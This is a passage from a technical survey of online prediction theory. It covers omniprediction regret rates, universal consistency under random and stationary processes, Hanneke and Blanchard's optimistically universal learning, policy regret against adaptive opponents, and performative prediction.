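over all losses $\ell$ and rules $D$ in the two classes, where $k_\ell(p)$ is a best prediction under $\ell$ for the forecast $p$. The rules see only the datum. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* also considers a harder comparison, in which the rival may take into account the action that the user chose.

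*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* gives an algorithm for a finite class of rules and all Lipschitz losses (those whose slope stays below a fixed bound). Its rate matches that of the best algorithms for a single loss, up to logarithmic factors. The forecasts need not be fully calibrated. To control the users' own losses, it is enough that, for every threshold $\theta$, the sum of the errors on rounds with forecasts below $\theta$ nearly equals the sum on the remaining rounds. To control the losses of the rival rules, the forecasts must also pass a test for each pair of loss and rule.

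The algorithm combines the two routes. It gives each test a weight that grows when the forecasts fail it, much as an averaging algorithm weights rules. The weighted tests combine into a single bet, and the algorithm looks for a forecast that makes this bet zero. Since the tests with thresholds are discontinuous, there may be no such forecast, so the algorithm randomises between two neighbouring forecasts where the bet changes sign.

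The paper states a similar bound for all bounded proper losses, but *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) shows that such a bound cannot hold in general. For the two rules $x$ and $x + 1/4$ on the interval $[0, 3/4]$, every forecaster can have an expected regret of at least $N/12$ under some bounded proper loss. Such a bound does hold if the rules have only finitely many possible predictions.

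The proof puts the threshold in the loss instead of the rule. Reality tosses a fair coin for each outcome and halves an interval after each toss, so that the datum is above some number $c$ exactly when the outcome is 1. One user acts when the forecast is above $c$, so the rule $x$ is perfect for this user. Another acts when the forecast is above $c + 1/4$, so the rule $x + 1/4$ is perfect for that user. A single forecast cannot be close to both thresholds. Once the interval is short, in every round at least one user's action is settled before the coin toss, and that user has an even chance of being wrong.

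This doesn't contradict Vovk's accuracy theorem, because the losses in the proof jump at the threshold, while the theorem is about users with continuous losses and continuous choice functions. Vovk also fixes each user's loss before letting the number of rounds go to infinity.

The order matters even for smooth losses. Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible regret for all mixable proper losses at once is of order $N^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, although for any finite list of them it stays bounded. For the lower bound, Reality divides the game into $J$ phases and tosses a coin with a different bias in each. One linear rule predicts slightly more than the bias and another slightly less, and in each phase one of them does better by chance. A loss chosen afterwards can give more weight to the phases in which a particular rule did better, which adds a constant amount to the regret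 per phase. This requires a loss that treats each bias separately, in an interval of width about $\sqrt{J/N}$. There is room for $J$ such intervals only if $J$ is at most of order $N^{1/3}$.

The table summarises the known rates for binary outcomes. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in $N$, except where the whole rate is logarithmic.

| Losses served at once | Rivals | Regret |
|---|---|---|
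| $M$ mixable proper losses | $K$ rules | $\ln(KM)/\eta$ |
| $M$ bounded losses | $K$ rules | $\sqrt{N\ln(KM)}$ |
| All Lipschitz losses | $K$ rules | $\sqrt{N\ln K}$ |
| All mixable proper losses | $K$ rules | $N^{1/3}(\ln K)^{2/3}/\eta$ |
| All bounded proper losses | two rules | $N$ |
| All bounded proper losses | constants | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| All Lipschitz proper losses | constants | $\ln N$ |

After a million rounds, $N^{1/3}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{N}$ is 1,000. Liu and colleagues also construct a single forecaster that achieves the first four rates at the same time. Its regret is bounded under square and logarithmic loss, and of order $\sqrt{N}$ under 0/1 loss.

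Other work from 2026 extends omniprediction to more than two outcomes. Farina and Perdomo derive such forecasts from ordinary on-line learning algorithms, so forecasting is efficient whenever the corresponding learning problem is. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) also reduces the problem to on-line learning, starting from Blackwell approachability, a theory of repeated games in which a player tries to steer a vector of average payoffs towards a target set.

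## What changes when the data come from a random process?

In Vovk's game, Reality may choose every datum in response to the predictions, but some data, such as the weather, don't depend on them. If the data come from a random process that the predictions don't affect, Predictor can also compete with discontinuous rules, and the data no longer have to stay in a compact set.

### Stone's theorem

Suppose the pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Each prediction rule then has an expected loss per round, and its average loss converges to that value by the law of large numbers. Let $L^*$ be the greatest lower bound of the expected losses of all measurable rules, including discontinuous ones such as thresholds. By Stone's theorem, some methods have an expected loss that approaches $L^*$ for every distribution.

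One such method finds the $k$ past data closest to the present datum and predicts their most common outcome. Blanchard and Jaillet (2022), in *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses*, recall that for outcomes 0 and 1 and data in a Euclidean space, this method is consistent if $k/n$ goes to zero and $k/\ln n$ goes to infinity, where $n$ is the number of rounds. For example, $k$ could be about $\sqrt{n}$, or 100 neighbours in round 10,000. Because $k/n$ goes to zero, the neighbours get closer to the present datum, and because $k$ grows, chance variations in their outcomes average out.

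A single neighbour is not enough if the outcomes are noisy. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.7 for every datum. Repeating the neighbour's outcome is like predicting rain at random with probability 0.7, which has an expected loss of 0.42, as calculated earlier. The majority outcome among 100 neighbours is almost always rain, so predicting it brings the expected loss close to the best possible value of 0.3.

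### Why continuity and boundedness come for free

Vovk uses two theorems to explain why Stone needed neither continuous rules nor bounded data. Luzin's theorem, combined with a standard result on extending continuous functions, implies that under mild conditions, for any $\epsilon > 0$, every measurable rule agrees with some continuous rule except on a set of data with probability at most $\epsilon$. By Ulam's theorem, every probability distribution on a space such as Euclidean space gives probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ to some compact set.

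For a rule with a threshold at $c$, the continuous rule can be the ramp between $c - \delta$ and $c$ used earlier. No single point lies in the interval $(c - \delta, c)$ for every positive $\delta$, so the probability of this interval goes to zero as $\delta$ does. If the data are uniform on $[0,1]$, a ramp of width 0.001 changes the prediction in about one round in a thousand. A normal distribution is not confined to a compact set, but it gives probability 0.9999 to the compact interval within 3.9 standard deviations of its mean.

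It follows that Vovk's own predictor competes with all measurable rules if the data are independent draws from a distribution on $[0,1]$. Let the losses be between 0 and 1, and let $D'$ be a continuous rule that agrees with $D$ except with probability $\epsilon$. By universal consistency and the law of large numbers,

$$L_N \le L_N(D') + o(N) \le L_N(D) + \epsilon N + o(N)$$

with probability one. The average regret against $D$ therefore has an upper limit of at most $\epsilon$, for every $\epsilon$.

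If the data have a normal distribution, they eventually leave every bounded interval, so Vovk's guarantee no longer applies directly. But Predictor can replace each datum $x$ with $x/(1+|x|)$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, and Luzin's theorem applies to the transformed data too.

### Predicting a stationary sequence

Tomorrow's weather depends on today's, so the draws are rarely independent. A weaker assumption is that the sequence is stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the distribution of any stretch of consecutive outcomes does not depend on where the stretch begins. A stationary process is ergodic if it is not a mixture of different stationary processes. Suppose we pick at random one of two coins with different biases and toss it forever. The tosses form a stationary process that is not ergodic, because the long-run frequency of heads depends on which coin we picked.

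*Guessing the output of a stationary binary time series* (Morvai, 2007) discusses two questions that Thomas Cover asked in 1975 about such sequences of zeros and ones. The first is whether an estimate for one fixed day can converge, as we learn more of the past before that day, to the true probability of a 1 given the entire past, whatever the process. Donald Ornstein constructed a scheme that does this with probability one. The second is whether a forecaster who makes a new estimate every day can ensure that, for every process, the difference between the estimate and the true conditional probability goes to zero with probability one. David Bailey proved that this is impossible.

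Prediction doesn't require a positive answer to the second question. If a forecaster applies Ornstein's scheme every day to the past observed so far, large errors may keep occurring forever, but they become rare. Bailey observed that the average error goes to zero. As shown earlier, acting on an estimated probability costs at most twice its error under 0/1 loss, so the average excess loss goes to zero as well. *Universal* prediction in this sense is the subject of a theorem by Paul Algoet. Let $q$ be the probability of a 1 given the entire past, and let

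$$L^* = \mathbb{E}\min(q, 1-q).$$

No strategy can have a long-run average loss below $L^*$, even one designed for the specific process. For example, if each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.8, then $L^* = 0.2$. Some strategies reach $L^*$ for every stationary ergodic process. *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series* (2008) derives the existence of such strategies from the results of Ornstein and Bailey.

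The predictor by Vovk that competes with all continuous stationary rules also reaches $L^*$ if it randomises. For every $m$, these rules include the best rule based on the last $m$ outcomes. The ergodic theorem, which extends the law of large numbers to such processes, implies that this rule's average loss converges to its expected loss, which falls to $L^*$ as $m$ grows. Because the guarantee holds for every sequence, Predictor achieves this optimal result without estimating the true probabilities.

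Other work extends these results beyond zeros and ones. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) generalises Ornstein's result to outcomes in any complete separable metric space, and *Universal Densities Exist for Every Finite Reference Measure* (2022) constructs a universal predictor for countably many possible outcomes. Despite Bailey's negative answer, some estimates converge to the true probabilities, either for restricted classes of processes or on rounds that the forecaster selects. Morvai and Weiss (2007) survey these estimates in *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series*.

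### Learning whenever learning is possible

Independence and stationarity are convenient assumptions, but learning doesn't require them. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) assumes only that learning is possible, which is the weakest assumption that could be enough.

In Hanneke's setting, a random process produces the data, and each outcome is $y_n = f(x_n)$ for a fixed but unknown measurable function $f$. A predictor learns under a process if, for every $f$, its average loss goes to zero with probability one. A process is learnable if some predictor, possibly designed for that process, learns under it. He calls a predictor optimistically universal if it learns under every learnable process. If such a predictor fails to learn under a process, every other predictor also fails for some $f$.

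He also considers predictors that stop receiving outcomes after some round and must predict all later ones. These predictors need a stronger property of the process: for any sets of data $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ with no point common to all of them, the long-run share of rounds with data in $A_k$ must go to zero as $k$ grows. Every stationary process has this property. So does a process that alternates between two points in ever longer blocks, although the frequencies of the points need not converge. An optimistically universal method exists if the predictor can keep adjusting its rule as new data arrive, but on the real line none exists if it must fix its rule when the outcomes stop.

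An on-line predictor, which receives every outcome, can learn under more processes. Suppose the datum is 1 in the first round, $1/2$ in the next two, $1/3$ in the next four, and so on, with each value lasting twice as long as the one before. A predictor that stores the outcome for each value makes at most 20 errors in a million rounds. But a predictor that stops receiving outcomes soon receives only new values. The stronger property fails here because, for every $k$, the data eventually stay in the set $\{1/k, 1/(k+1), \ldots\}$, and these sets have no common point.

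Hanneke proves that if the data space is infinite, no statistical test can reliably decide from the data whether a process is learnable, so learnability is a real assumption.

### Counting new regions

Hanneke proved that if the loss is bounded, every learnable process must satisfy the condition on countable partitions mentioned earlier. For every division of the data space into measurable cells $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, with probability one,

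$$\frac{\bigl|\{k : A_k \text{ contains some } x_n \text{ with } n \le N\}\bigr|}{N} \to 0.$$

The intervals $(1/(k+1), 1/k]$, for $k = 1, 2, \ldots$, divide $(0,1]$ into infinitely many cells. If the data are independent uniform draws from $[0,1]$, the $k$th cell has probability $1/(k(k+1))$, and a million draws fall in only about 1,770 different cells. If instead $x_n = 1/n$, every point falls in a new cell, so the condition fails.

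Independent draws satisfy the condition for every partition. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a $K$ such that the cells after the $K$th have a total probability of less than $\epsilon$. The number of cells visited in $N$ draws is at most $K$ plus the number of draws outside the first $K$ cells, and the latter is eventually below $\epsilon N$. This holds even for uniform draws, which practically never repeat a value, because the partition must be fixed before the draws and so cannot give each one its own cell. A partition can give each term its own cell if the sequence is known in advance, as $1/n$ is.

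The condition is necessary because past outcomes do not help on the first visit to a cell. Suppose a process keeps entering new cells at a positive rate, and a coin toss for each cell decides whether $f$ is 0 or 1 there. Every predictor is then wrong on each first visit with probability $1/2$. So for any given predictor, at least one result of the coin tosses gives a function $f$ that it fails to learn.

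Hanneke conjectured that the condition was also sufficient. He offered $1,000 for an answer and $5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal on-line predictor exists. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved that the condition is sufficient and that such a predictor exists.

### A nearest-neighbour rule with a cap

The nearest-neighbour method is the natural candidate for a universal predictor, but it fails under some learnable processes because one misleading data point can cause any number of errors. For example, let $f$ be 1 at fractions whose denominator is a power of 2, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the data start at $1/2$ and then approach it through points where $f$ is 0, each a quarter as far from $1/2$ as the one before. Every new point is closer to $1/2$ than to any other earlier point, so the method wrongly predicts 1 each time.

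| Datum | Outcome | Nearest neighbour | Capped nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | – | – |
| 0.525 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50625 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5015625 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.500390625 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blanchard's process consists of longer and longer runs of this kind around randomly chosen fractions. The share of rounds on which the nearest-neighbour method is wrong approaches 1. The process is still learnable, because the data spread evenly over the interval in the long run. Taking a majority vote among more neighbours doesn't help unless their number grows almost as fast as $n$.

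The last column of the table shows Blanchard's solution. His predictor keeps a list of past data and proceeds as follows:

1. If the datum has occurred before, repeat its outcome.
2. Otherwise, repeat the outcome of the nearest datum on the list, and add the new datum to the list.
3. Remove a datum from the list once it has served as nearest neighbour twice.

In the table, 0.5 leaves the list after two errors, and the later predictions are right. In the full process, this predictor makes at most three errors in nearly every run, including one at the fraction itself. Since the runs keep getting longer, its error rate goes to zero.

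More generally, a cap of two means that many errors must involve many different neighbours. For data in $[0,1]$, Blanchard first considers the function that is 1 up to $1/2$ and 0 above it. He partitions the interval into cells that narrow towards $1/2$. If errors continued at a positive rate, the data would have to enter new cells at a positive rate, which the counting condition excludes. He then extends the argument to all measurable functions, all separable metric data spaces and all bounded losses that satisfy a weak form of the triangle inequality.

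### Rare but enormous errors

If losses have no upper bound, a few errors made when the data first enter new regions can dominate the average loss. Suppose the data are independent uniform draws from $[0,1]$, and $f$ equals $4^k$ or $-4^k$ on the interval from $2^{-k}$ to $2^{1-k}$, with the sign chosen by a separate coin toss for each $k$. The data first enter this interval after about $2^k$ rounds. The predictor then has an even chance of getting the sign wrong, and under absolute loss that error adds about $2^k$ to its average loss. So even independent draws are not learnable when $f$ can be any measurable function.

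*Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* proves that when losses are unbounded, a process is learnable only if, with probability one, it visits finitely many different points. A rule that remembers the outcome at each point learns every such process, so it is optimistically universal. The proof has to show that every process that visits infinitely many points also enters infinitely many cells of some partition. If each point were assigned to cell $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, independently of the others, the cells need not be measurable, so the proof builds them from many tiny intervals in random positions. The intervals are so short that points the process has already visited usually fall in different ones, which makes their assignments almost independent.

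Blanchard and Jaillet avoid this negative result with a mild restriction on the outcomes. For every $\epsilon > 0$ there must be a number $M$ such that outcomes farther than $M$ from some fixed point contribute at most $\epsilon$ to the long-run average distance from that point. (For other losses, the loss replaces the distance.) For independent draws, this means that the average distance is finite. The function in the example violates the condition because its average size is infinite. The results for bounded losses carry over under this condition. For square loss and stationary ergodic processes, a finite second moment is therefore enough, whereas earlier results required a finite fourth moment.

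### When an adversary chooses the outcomes

In Hanneke's setting, $f$ determines every outcome. Blanchard and Jaillet let an adversary choose the outcomes, as in Vovk's game, while a random process still produces the data. The adversary may use the predictor's earlier predictions and random draws but does not know the current draw. The goal is now for the average regret against every measurable rule to have an upper limit of at most zero with probability one, instead of for the average loss to be zero in the limit.

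Copying past outcomes is no longer enough. Suppose the outcomes are independent draws from three equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. A predictor that predicts one of these points in every round is off by $\sqrt{3}$ in two thirds of the rounds, so its average distance from the outcome is about 1.15. Always predicting the centre gives an average distance of 1.

Blanchard and Jaillet therefore combine the capped nearest-neighbour rule with the averaging method. They link each new datum to an earlier neighbour and divide the linked data into groups of limited depth. Within each group, the predictor draws from a finite set of constant predictions, using exponential weights that favour those with small losses in that group. In this version, a datum usually serves as a neighbour only once, but with a small probability it serves twice.

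The groups must be long enough to learn the best constant. For outcomes 0 and 1 under 0/1 loss, 35 rounds are enough to keep the average expected regret against both constants below 0.1 for any sequence of outcomes. If the loss is bounded and every accuracy can be reached in a fixed number of rounds in this way, the counting condition is again necessary and sufficient. This covers all bounded sets in Euclidean space and even countably many labels under 0/1 loss.

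Blanchard and Jaillet also construct a bounded space of outcomes for which no fixed number of rounds is enough. In such spaces, the process must have the stronger property that Hanneke introduced for predictors that stop receiving outcomes. Optimistically universal predictors exist in both cases.

They also prove that, when there are no data, some predictor competes with every constant under absolute loss on any sequence of real numbers, however large the numbers get. The earlier example with outcomes of $10^n$ and $-10^n$ left this question open. If the loss is the distance raised to a power greater than 1, no predictor can compete with every constant on all such sequences.

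### Smaller classes of rules

An optimistically universal predictor can exist for a class of rules but not for a smaller class within it. For example, one exists for the class of all measurable rules but not for thresholds on the real line. This can happen because more processes are learnable when there are fewer rules to compete with, and a universal predictor has to handle all of them.

Hanneke and Wang characterise all classes of rules that predict 0 or 1. They use a larger version of the Littlestone tree, called a VCL tree. Its top node has one datum, each node on the next level has two data, and so on. A node with $k$ data has $2^k$ branches, one for every way to assign 0 or 1 to them, and every finite path must agree with some rule in the class. There are three cases:

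- If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, every process is learnable, and one predictor learns under all of them.
- If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, every process is learnable, but no single predictor learns under all of them.
- If the class has an infinite VCL tree, some processes are not learnable, and an optimistically universal predictor may or may not exist.

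Threshold rules belong to the second case. For any two data $a < b$, no threshold rule predicts 1 at $a$ and 0 at $b$, so the tree cannot have a second level.

In the third case, a process is learnable if and only if some countable list of rules approximates every rule in the class well enough on that process. More precisely, for each rule in the class, the first $i_n$ rules on the list must include one whose share of disagreements with it goes to zero, where $\ln i_n$ is negligible compared with $n$. Averaging can handle lists of this length because its regret against $i_n$ rules is of order $\sqrt{n \ln i_n}$. An optimistically universal predictor exists if and only if one list works for all learnable processes. The same characterisation holds when an adversary chooses the outcomes and the goal is low regret.

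*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) allows countably many labels and lets Predictor know the entire sequence of data in advance. When some rule in the class is always right, there are three possibilities: the number of errors stays bounded, it grows logarithmically, or no predictor can make its share of errors go to zero. Thresholds show how knowing the data helps. A threshold can divide $N$ known data points in at most $N + 1$ ways. If Predictor always follows the majority of the remaining possibilities, each error rules out at least half of them, so Predictor makes at most 19 errors in a million rounds.

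With infinitely many labels, an infinite tree is not enough for an adversary to win. The known sequence has to include data from every branch, and the labels of data on other branches could reveal which branch the adversary will take next. The 2026 paper therefore requires trees in which all rules below a node agree on the data that come earlier in the tree, level by level. Every class with an infinite tree also has one of this kind when there are two labels, but not always when there are infinitely many. The paper also determines which classes are learnable when the predictor knows only the process that generates the data.

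### Restricting the rules or the data

Vovk's theorem and these results make different restrictions for the same purpose, which is to make past rounds relevant to new ones.

| Result | Data | Outcomes | Rival rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vovk | any sequence in a compact set | any sequence in a compact set | continuous |
| Stone | independent draws | drawn together with the data | measurable |
| Blanchard | few new cells | a fixed function of the datum | measurable |
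| Blanchard and Jaillet | few new cells | chosen by an adversary | measurable |

Vovk considers only continuous rules, so a past observation helps whenever it is close to the present one. Blanchard and Jaillet allow any measurable rule, so past observations help only if the process returns often enough to cells it has already visited.

Neither guarantee implies the other. The sequence $x_n = 1/n$ violates the counting condition, but it stays in $[0,1]$, so Vovk's theorem covers it. Another process stays at $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$ in turn, each time for twice as long as before, and its outcome switches between 0 and 1 whenever the value changes. Blanchard's predictor makes at most 20 errors in a million rounds. A continuous rule's predictions converge to its value at 0, so in the long run it does no better than a constant. The average absolute loss of the better of the constants 0 and 1 keeps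 varying between $1/3$ and $1/2$. Vovk's guarantee therefore allows a much larger loss here than Blanchard's.

The two approaches agree if the process has Hanneke's stronger property. The argument with Luzin's theorem works without independence, as long as a continuous rule can differ from the given measurable rule on an arbitrarily small share of rounds. For a threshold at $c$, the intervals strictly between $c - \delta$ and $c$ shrink to the empty set as $\delta$ goes to zero, so the stronger property makes the share of rounds that fall in them go to zero. A similar approximation works for every measurable rule on $[0,1]$. Vovk's predictor therefore competes with all measurable rules under such a process, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

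Allowing discontinuous rules requires that the data not react to the predictions. Blanchard and Jaillet let the outcomes react, but the process that generates the data has to be fixed in advance. In the game with thresholds, Reality defeats every predictor by using each prediction to choose the next datum. Blanchard and Jaillet's guarantee also holds only with probability one, whereas Vovk's deterministic predictor succeeds on every sequence.

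## What if the predictions influence the outcomes?

Regret compares Predictor and a rule on the sequence that occurred. If the predictions influence the data and outcomes, Vovk's guarantee still holds, but a different sequence might have occurred if Predictor had followed the rule.

### Small and big decision makers

Vovk contrasts small decision makers with big ones, whose decisions affect Reality's later behaviour. Someone who buys a few shares is small, but a fund whose orders move the price is big. An electricity company that keeps its demand forecasts to itself is also small. Suppose instead that it publishes a forecast of 100 units, and customers respond by cutting their demand to 90. Under square loss, the company loses 100, while a rule that predicts 90 loses nothing. But publishing a forecast of 90 might not have helped the company. Nobody would have saved electricity, and if demand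 had then been 100, the loss would have been the same.

For a big decision maker, the loss of a rule $D$ should therefore be computed on the data and outcomes that $D$'s predictions would have produced, but Predictor never sees that sequence.

### A game in which Reality copies the prediction

Vovk gives an example without data, in which predictions and outcomes are 0 or 1 and the losses are as follows.

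| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction 1 | 2 | 0 |

Reality always announces the bit that Predictor just predicted. Predictor believes that the outcome will be 0 whatever it predicts, so it always predicts 0. Every outcome is then 0, as Predictor expected, and Predictor loses 1 per round.

After 100 rounds, Predictor has lost 100. On the same sequence, the rule "always 0" loses 100 and the rule "always 1" loses 200, so Predictor's regret is 0 against the first rule and $-100$ against the second. But if Predictor had always predicted 1, every outcome would have been 1 and its total loss would have been zero.

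Better forecasts would not help, because Predictor already gives the outcome 0 a probability of 1 in every round and is always right. No Skeptic can win anything from these forecasts. The result depends on Predictor's initial belief. If $p$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is 1, the expected loss is $1 + p$ for predicting 0 and $2 - 2p$ for predicting 1, so Predictor chooses 0 when $p$ is below $1/3$. A Predictor that started with $p = 1/2$ would predict 1, see the outcome 1, and continue with no loss. Both ways of playing have no regret against either constant rule.

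Vovk attributes the problem to Predictor being greedy, which means that it exploits what it believes and never explores. A single prediction of 1 would have refuted the belief. He suggests that a Skeptic who tests a theory should place imaginary bets and also "venture in the real world" by trying decisions that look bad according to the theory. Tests that use only the outcomes that occurred can't show what would have happened after a different prediction.

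### When low regret rules out the better strategy

Low regret is compatible with both good and bad play in the copying game, but it can be incompatible with good play in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the first player's losses are as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 | 2 |

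The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the player's previous move. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, the player loses 1 less by defecting than by cooperating. The regret against "always defect" is therefore the number of rounds in which the player cooperated. A player with low regret must defect almost always, so the opponent does too, and the player loses about 2 per round. A player who always cooperates loses only 1 per round, but has an average regret of 1.

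*How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) presents an algorithm that can lead to cooperation in this game, whereas earlier algorithms for expert advice lead to mutual defection. Under certain conditions, it does as well in the long run as the best expert. Exploring is harder here than in the copying game. After a defection, the player loses 3 on the first cooperative move, and the opponent cooperates only in the next round, so the player has to keep cooperating for a while to see the benefit. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2004) analyses several ways to balance such trials against using the expert that looks best.

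### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, replace ordinary regret with a measure that includes the opponent's reaction. Let $a_n$ be the player's action in round $n$, and let the loss $f_n(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on all actions so far. The policy regret against always playing $b$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^N f_n(a_1, \ldots, a_n) - \sum_{n=1}^N f_n(b, \ldots, b).$$

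Ordinary regret has $f_n(a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}, b)$ in the second sum. This is the loss if the player had switched to $b$ for only that round, while the opponent reacted to the original actions. Arora and colleagues point out that a player can achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some action always makes every action lose 1 in the next round, repeating it keeps the regret bounded, although the player loses 1 in almost every round.

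The function $f_n$ already includes any reaction within the same round, so the copying game needs a small change to show the difference. Let Reality announce 0 in the first round and then copy the previous prediction. If Predictor always predicts 0, its ordinary regret against "always 1" is still $-N$. Its policy regret is $N - 2$, because always predicting 1 would have cost 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. (Dividing the losses by 2 brings them into the required range.)

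No player can guarantee that the average policy regret goes to zero against every opponent. To see why, suppose the player chooses action $b$ in the first round with positive probability $p$. The opponent sets the first loss to 0 and every later loss to 1 if the first action was $b$, and to 0 otherwise. The player's expected total loss over $N$ rounds is $p(N-1)$, while always playing any other action would have given zero loss. With two actions, the opponent can choose $b$ so that $p$ is at least $1/2$. Exploration doesn't help because the first action determines all later losses. The ordinary regret is zero, since the current action never affects the current loss.

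*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret. A player who always cooperates against tit for tat has no policy regret relative to either constant action, but the player's ordinary regret grows by 1 per round.

### Opponents with a limited memory

Better guarantees are possible if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and use it to choose one action for each batch of $\tau$ rounds. The player repeats that action throughout the batch, then gives the algorithm the average loss as if the batch were a single round.

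If $\tau$ is greater than $m$, only the first $m$ losses in a batch can depend on actions from earlier batches. The other losses are exactly what they would have been if the player had always chosen that action. So if the original algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{N}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Nm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The middle term allows for a loss of 1 in each of the first $m$ rounds of every batch, and the last term covers an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the effect of old actions but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. If $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt{J}$, the best batch length is of order $N^{1/3}$ and the policy regret is of order $N^{2/3}$. With two actions, a memory of one round, and a million rounds in total, batches of 47 rounds give a policy regret of at most about 42,700, or 0.043 per round.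 This bound holds even if the player sees only the loss of the action taken, which is called bandit feedback.

The rate $N^{2/3}$ is close to the best possible with bandit feedback. A penalty for switching actions is a reaction with a memory of one round, and *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) constructs losses for which only a switch reveals which action is better. The player then loses order $N^{2/3}$, either through penalties for switching often enough to find the better action or by switching less and playing the worse one too often. The losses in this construction can drift without limit, but *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves nearly the same lower bound for losses between 0 and 1. A player who sees the losses of all actions can keep the regret, including penalties, to order $\sqrt{N}$.

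The exact rate was unknown until Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, showed that for $K$ actions and $N \ge K$ rounds it is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}N^{2/3}}{\ln^{2/3}(2 + N/K)},$$

up to a constant factor. Simple batches are therefore not optimal. Gan's algorithm switches a few times at random moments within each batch and gives more weight to the losses observed close to a switch. For two actions and a million rounds, the denominator is about 5.6.

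Vovk's Predictor sees the outcome and can compute what any other prediction would have lost on it, but it cannot tell whether another prediction would have changed the outcome. In the copying game, Predictor cannot learn from the outcome 0 that predicting 1 would have led to a different outcome. Bandit feedback is therefore the better comparison for a big decision maker.

Policy regret also doesn't extend easily to all continuous rules. If the data do not react to the predictions, a finite list of rules can take the place of the actions. For infinitely many rules, the earlier proofs replace a rule with a slightly different one and rely on the two having almost the same losses. This can fail if people react to a threshold, because a tiny change in the prediction may then change the outcome completely.

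### Can reactive events be forecast?

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a prediction performative if making it can change reality, which may make the prediction false or self-fulfilling. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954 with fixed-point theorems. If the forecast $p$ leads to the event with probability $g(p)$, and $g$ is continuous, then $g(p) = p$ for some $p$, and this forecast is correct.

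If $g$ jumps, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests forecasting the outcome conditional on something that separates it from the forecast. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic changes how many drivers take a road, but may not change the travel time for a given number of cars. Correct conditional forecasts then exist, but the usual scoring rules generally fail to reward them.

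*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find accurate forecasts even when $g$ jumps. The data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the outcome may depend on the datum and the forecast in any way. Perdomo runs Vovk's K29 algorithm for $n$ rounds, each of which produces a rule for turning data into forecasts. For every new case, the final forecaster picks one of these $n$ rules at random. This works because K29 keeps past errors small even when Reality chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast, so it can also handle people's reactions to the forecast. For 100 test functions that are continuous in the forecast and have values between $-1$ and 1, a million rounds bring every weighted average error below about 0.022 with 99% probability.

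### Accurate but undesirable forecasts

Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be as bad as possible under square loss. Suppose there are no data and

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 1/2, \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

No single forecast is correct, but forecasts chosen with equal probability from $1/2$ and a number slightly above it pass every continuous test almost perfectly. Their expected square loss is about $0.25$. Always forecasting 0 would reduce the expected loss to $0.01$, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

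In this example, accuracy even forces the forecasts towards the worst value, $1/2$. The expected error $g(p) - p$ always points towards $1/2$, so the test with weight $1/2 - p$ pushes the forecasts there, as in Dawid's example. The universally consistent algorithm for square loss built from K29 includes this test, so its average loss is also $0.25$. A predictor that alternates between 0 and 1 loses only $0.01$ per round. Half the outcomes are then 1, so the best constant prediction loses $0.25$ per round, and the alternating predictor has strongly negative regret. It fails the continuous tests, but only by errors of 0.01.

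Researchers on performative prediction distinguish two goals. A predictor is performatively stable if no other rule would have a lower expected loss on the data and outcomes that the predictor brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a lower expected loss when each is judged on the data and outcomes it brings about itself. Stability corresponds to low ordinary regret and optimality to low policy regret. Perdomo proves that accurate forecasts of binary outcomes are stable under square loss, but the example shows that they need not be optimal.

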